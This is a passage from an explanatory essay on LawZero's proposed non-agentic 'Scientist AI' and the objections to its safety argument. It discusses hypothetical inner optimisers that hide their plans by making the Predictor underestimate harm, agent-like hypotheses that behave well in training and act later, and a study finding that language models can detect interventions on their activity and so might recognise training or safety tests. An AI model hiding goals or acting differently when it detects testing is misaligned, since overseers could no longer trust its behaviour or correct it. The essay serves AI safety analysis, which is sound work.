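Taylor's worry about optimization daemons also applies to the Predictor, since part of the network might come to pursue a goal of its own. The team calls such a part an inner optimiser and replies that it would have two options. It could let its plans appear in the Explainer's statements, where people might notice them, or it could hide them and make the Predictor repeatedly underestimate harm. Those underestimates would raise the loss, and the combination of them that the inner optimiser would need should be rare.

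But the increase in loss could be very small, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of questions and a few thousand wrong answers might hardly affect it. The team accepts that a Predictor that errs on only a few questions can fall in the same band as honest ones. The reply, like the theorem, therefore depends on rarity and on the size of C_bad.

The Explainer's statements are also useful only if their words keep their usual meanings. When asked which part of the programme would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings would drift. For example, "the patient is safe" might come to mean something slightly different inside the network. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the system uses words as an ordinary language model does.

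Drift is part of a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model's output reflect the knowledge stored in it. The team says it has only partly solved this problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objects more generally that training on truth alone keeps whatever predicts well. A rich enough range of hypotheses will include some that behave like agents, predicting accurately during training and later using their predictions as actions. Telling the system which statements are true or false can't eliminate these, because they get the same answers right as hypotheses that only predict. Wason's students had the same trouble with triples like 8-10-12, which fitted both their own rule and his.

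One reply to Demski is that a designer could exclude such hypotheses by restricting the system's beliefs to a simple form, such as a diagram of probabilistic links between variables. LawZero can't easily use this reply because its design admits causal models written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, so that it can express every known scientific theory. The team argues instead that a prior favouring short descriptions gives little weight to models with a hidden agenda, and that nothing in training favours networks that behave like agents.

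Demski and LawZero could both be right, because Demski's point is about what the evidence can rule out and LawZero's is about what training is likely to produce. If they are, the design can't guarantee a Predictor without goals, but it might make one very probable. That would be enough for most purposes if somebody could show that C_bad and R_shell are small.

Demski also doubts that complete disinterest is desirable. If many people trusted a system that ignored its own influence, its forecasts could become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, like the 90% forecast for the bank. Demski would rather have the system tell users when more than one forecast could come true, and leave important decisions to them. LawZero's scaffold could do this without any change to the Predictor.

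People can still use a system with no goals to pursue their own. Demski points out that users can make an agent out of a predictor by asking the right questions, such as what they would be doing today if they were soon to own a terrible weapon. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that the public version refuse questions about how agents behave and filter out others likely to cause serious harm. These restrictions on users are necessary because the Predictor has no preferences that would stop it from helping a murderer.

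### Experiments and competition

The Predictor has no drive to find out more, but Bengio and colleagues argue that its probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments. The scaffold could rank possible malaria trials by expected information gain and leave people to run them, and each result would become a new record.

So the need for experiments doesn't rule out the design. Audited code could run cheap, harmless tests automatically, but the safety argument would no longer apply if the Predictor were trained on feedback from its own experiments.

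The Explainer may be harder to build without goals. If Byrnes is right that a thinker has to learn from reward which thoughts are useful, the Explainer will need something similar. LawZero could reward it for explanations that improve predictions on fixed data, which is an epistemic standard. Nobody knows whether that reward would be enough for it to solve a problem that takes a human scientist years.

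In April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Bengio about competition, since companies want agents that do things. Bengio replied that an honest predictor can serve as the basis of an agent. The system could estimate how probable it is that an action will achieve the user's goal and be safe, then choose actions based on those estimates. He believes the same kind of mathematics can provide safety guarantees for such an agent, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* doesn't cover that case. The agent would pursue outcomes, although its goals would come from the user.

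Bengio also expects the Scientist AI to reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations, because it would learn causes rather than imitate text. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that companies would be investing in the design if it were true. Bengio thinks companies are too busy competing to try a different approach, and said he had not yet published the mathematics. Neither argument settles much, and directly comparing trained models would be far more useful.

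Cost is the more immediate obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio says the design can reuse existing network architectures and most of the same data. But the safety argument depends on the Predictor not starting from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay to train one from scratch to keep the guarantees. A guardrail for other companies' agents might need less money, but it would still have to interpret what those agents were doing.

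### What LawZero has built so far

Much of the design is still a specification. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also lists the properties that the training score must have, but the team says only that it should be possible to construct such a score. The accuracy results assume enough data and computing power, and the team has not worked out how far short a system with limited data or computing power would fall. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the safety case a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

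In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, and it tested existing language models rather than the Scientist AI. The researchers blanked out part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the same kind of blanking in training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about safety tests that a model could detect, but it isn't evidence that the Scientist AI works.

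Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero plans two sets of experiments. In one, it would train small models from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would adapt existing open models to behave more like the Scientist AI. The second approach lacks the mathematical guarantees, but it could quickly show whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable.

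LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
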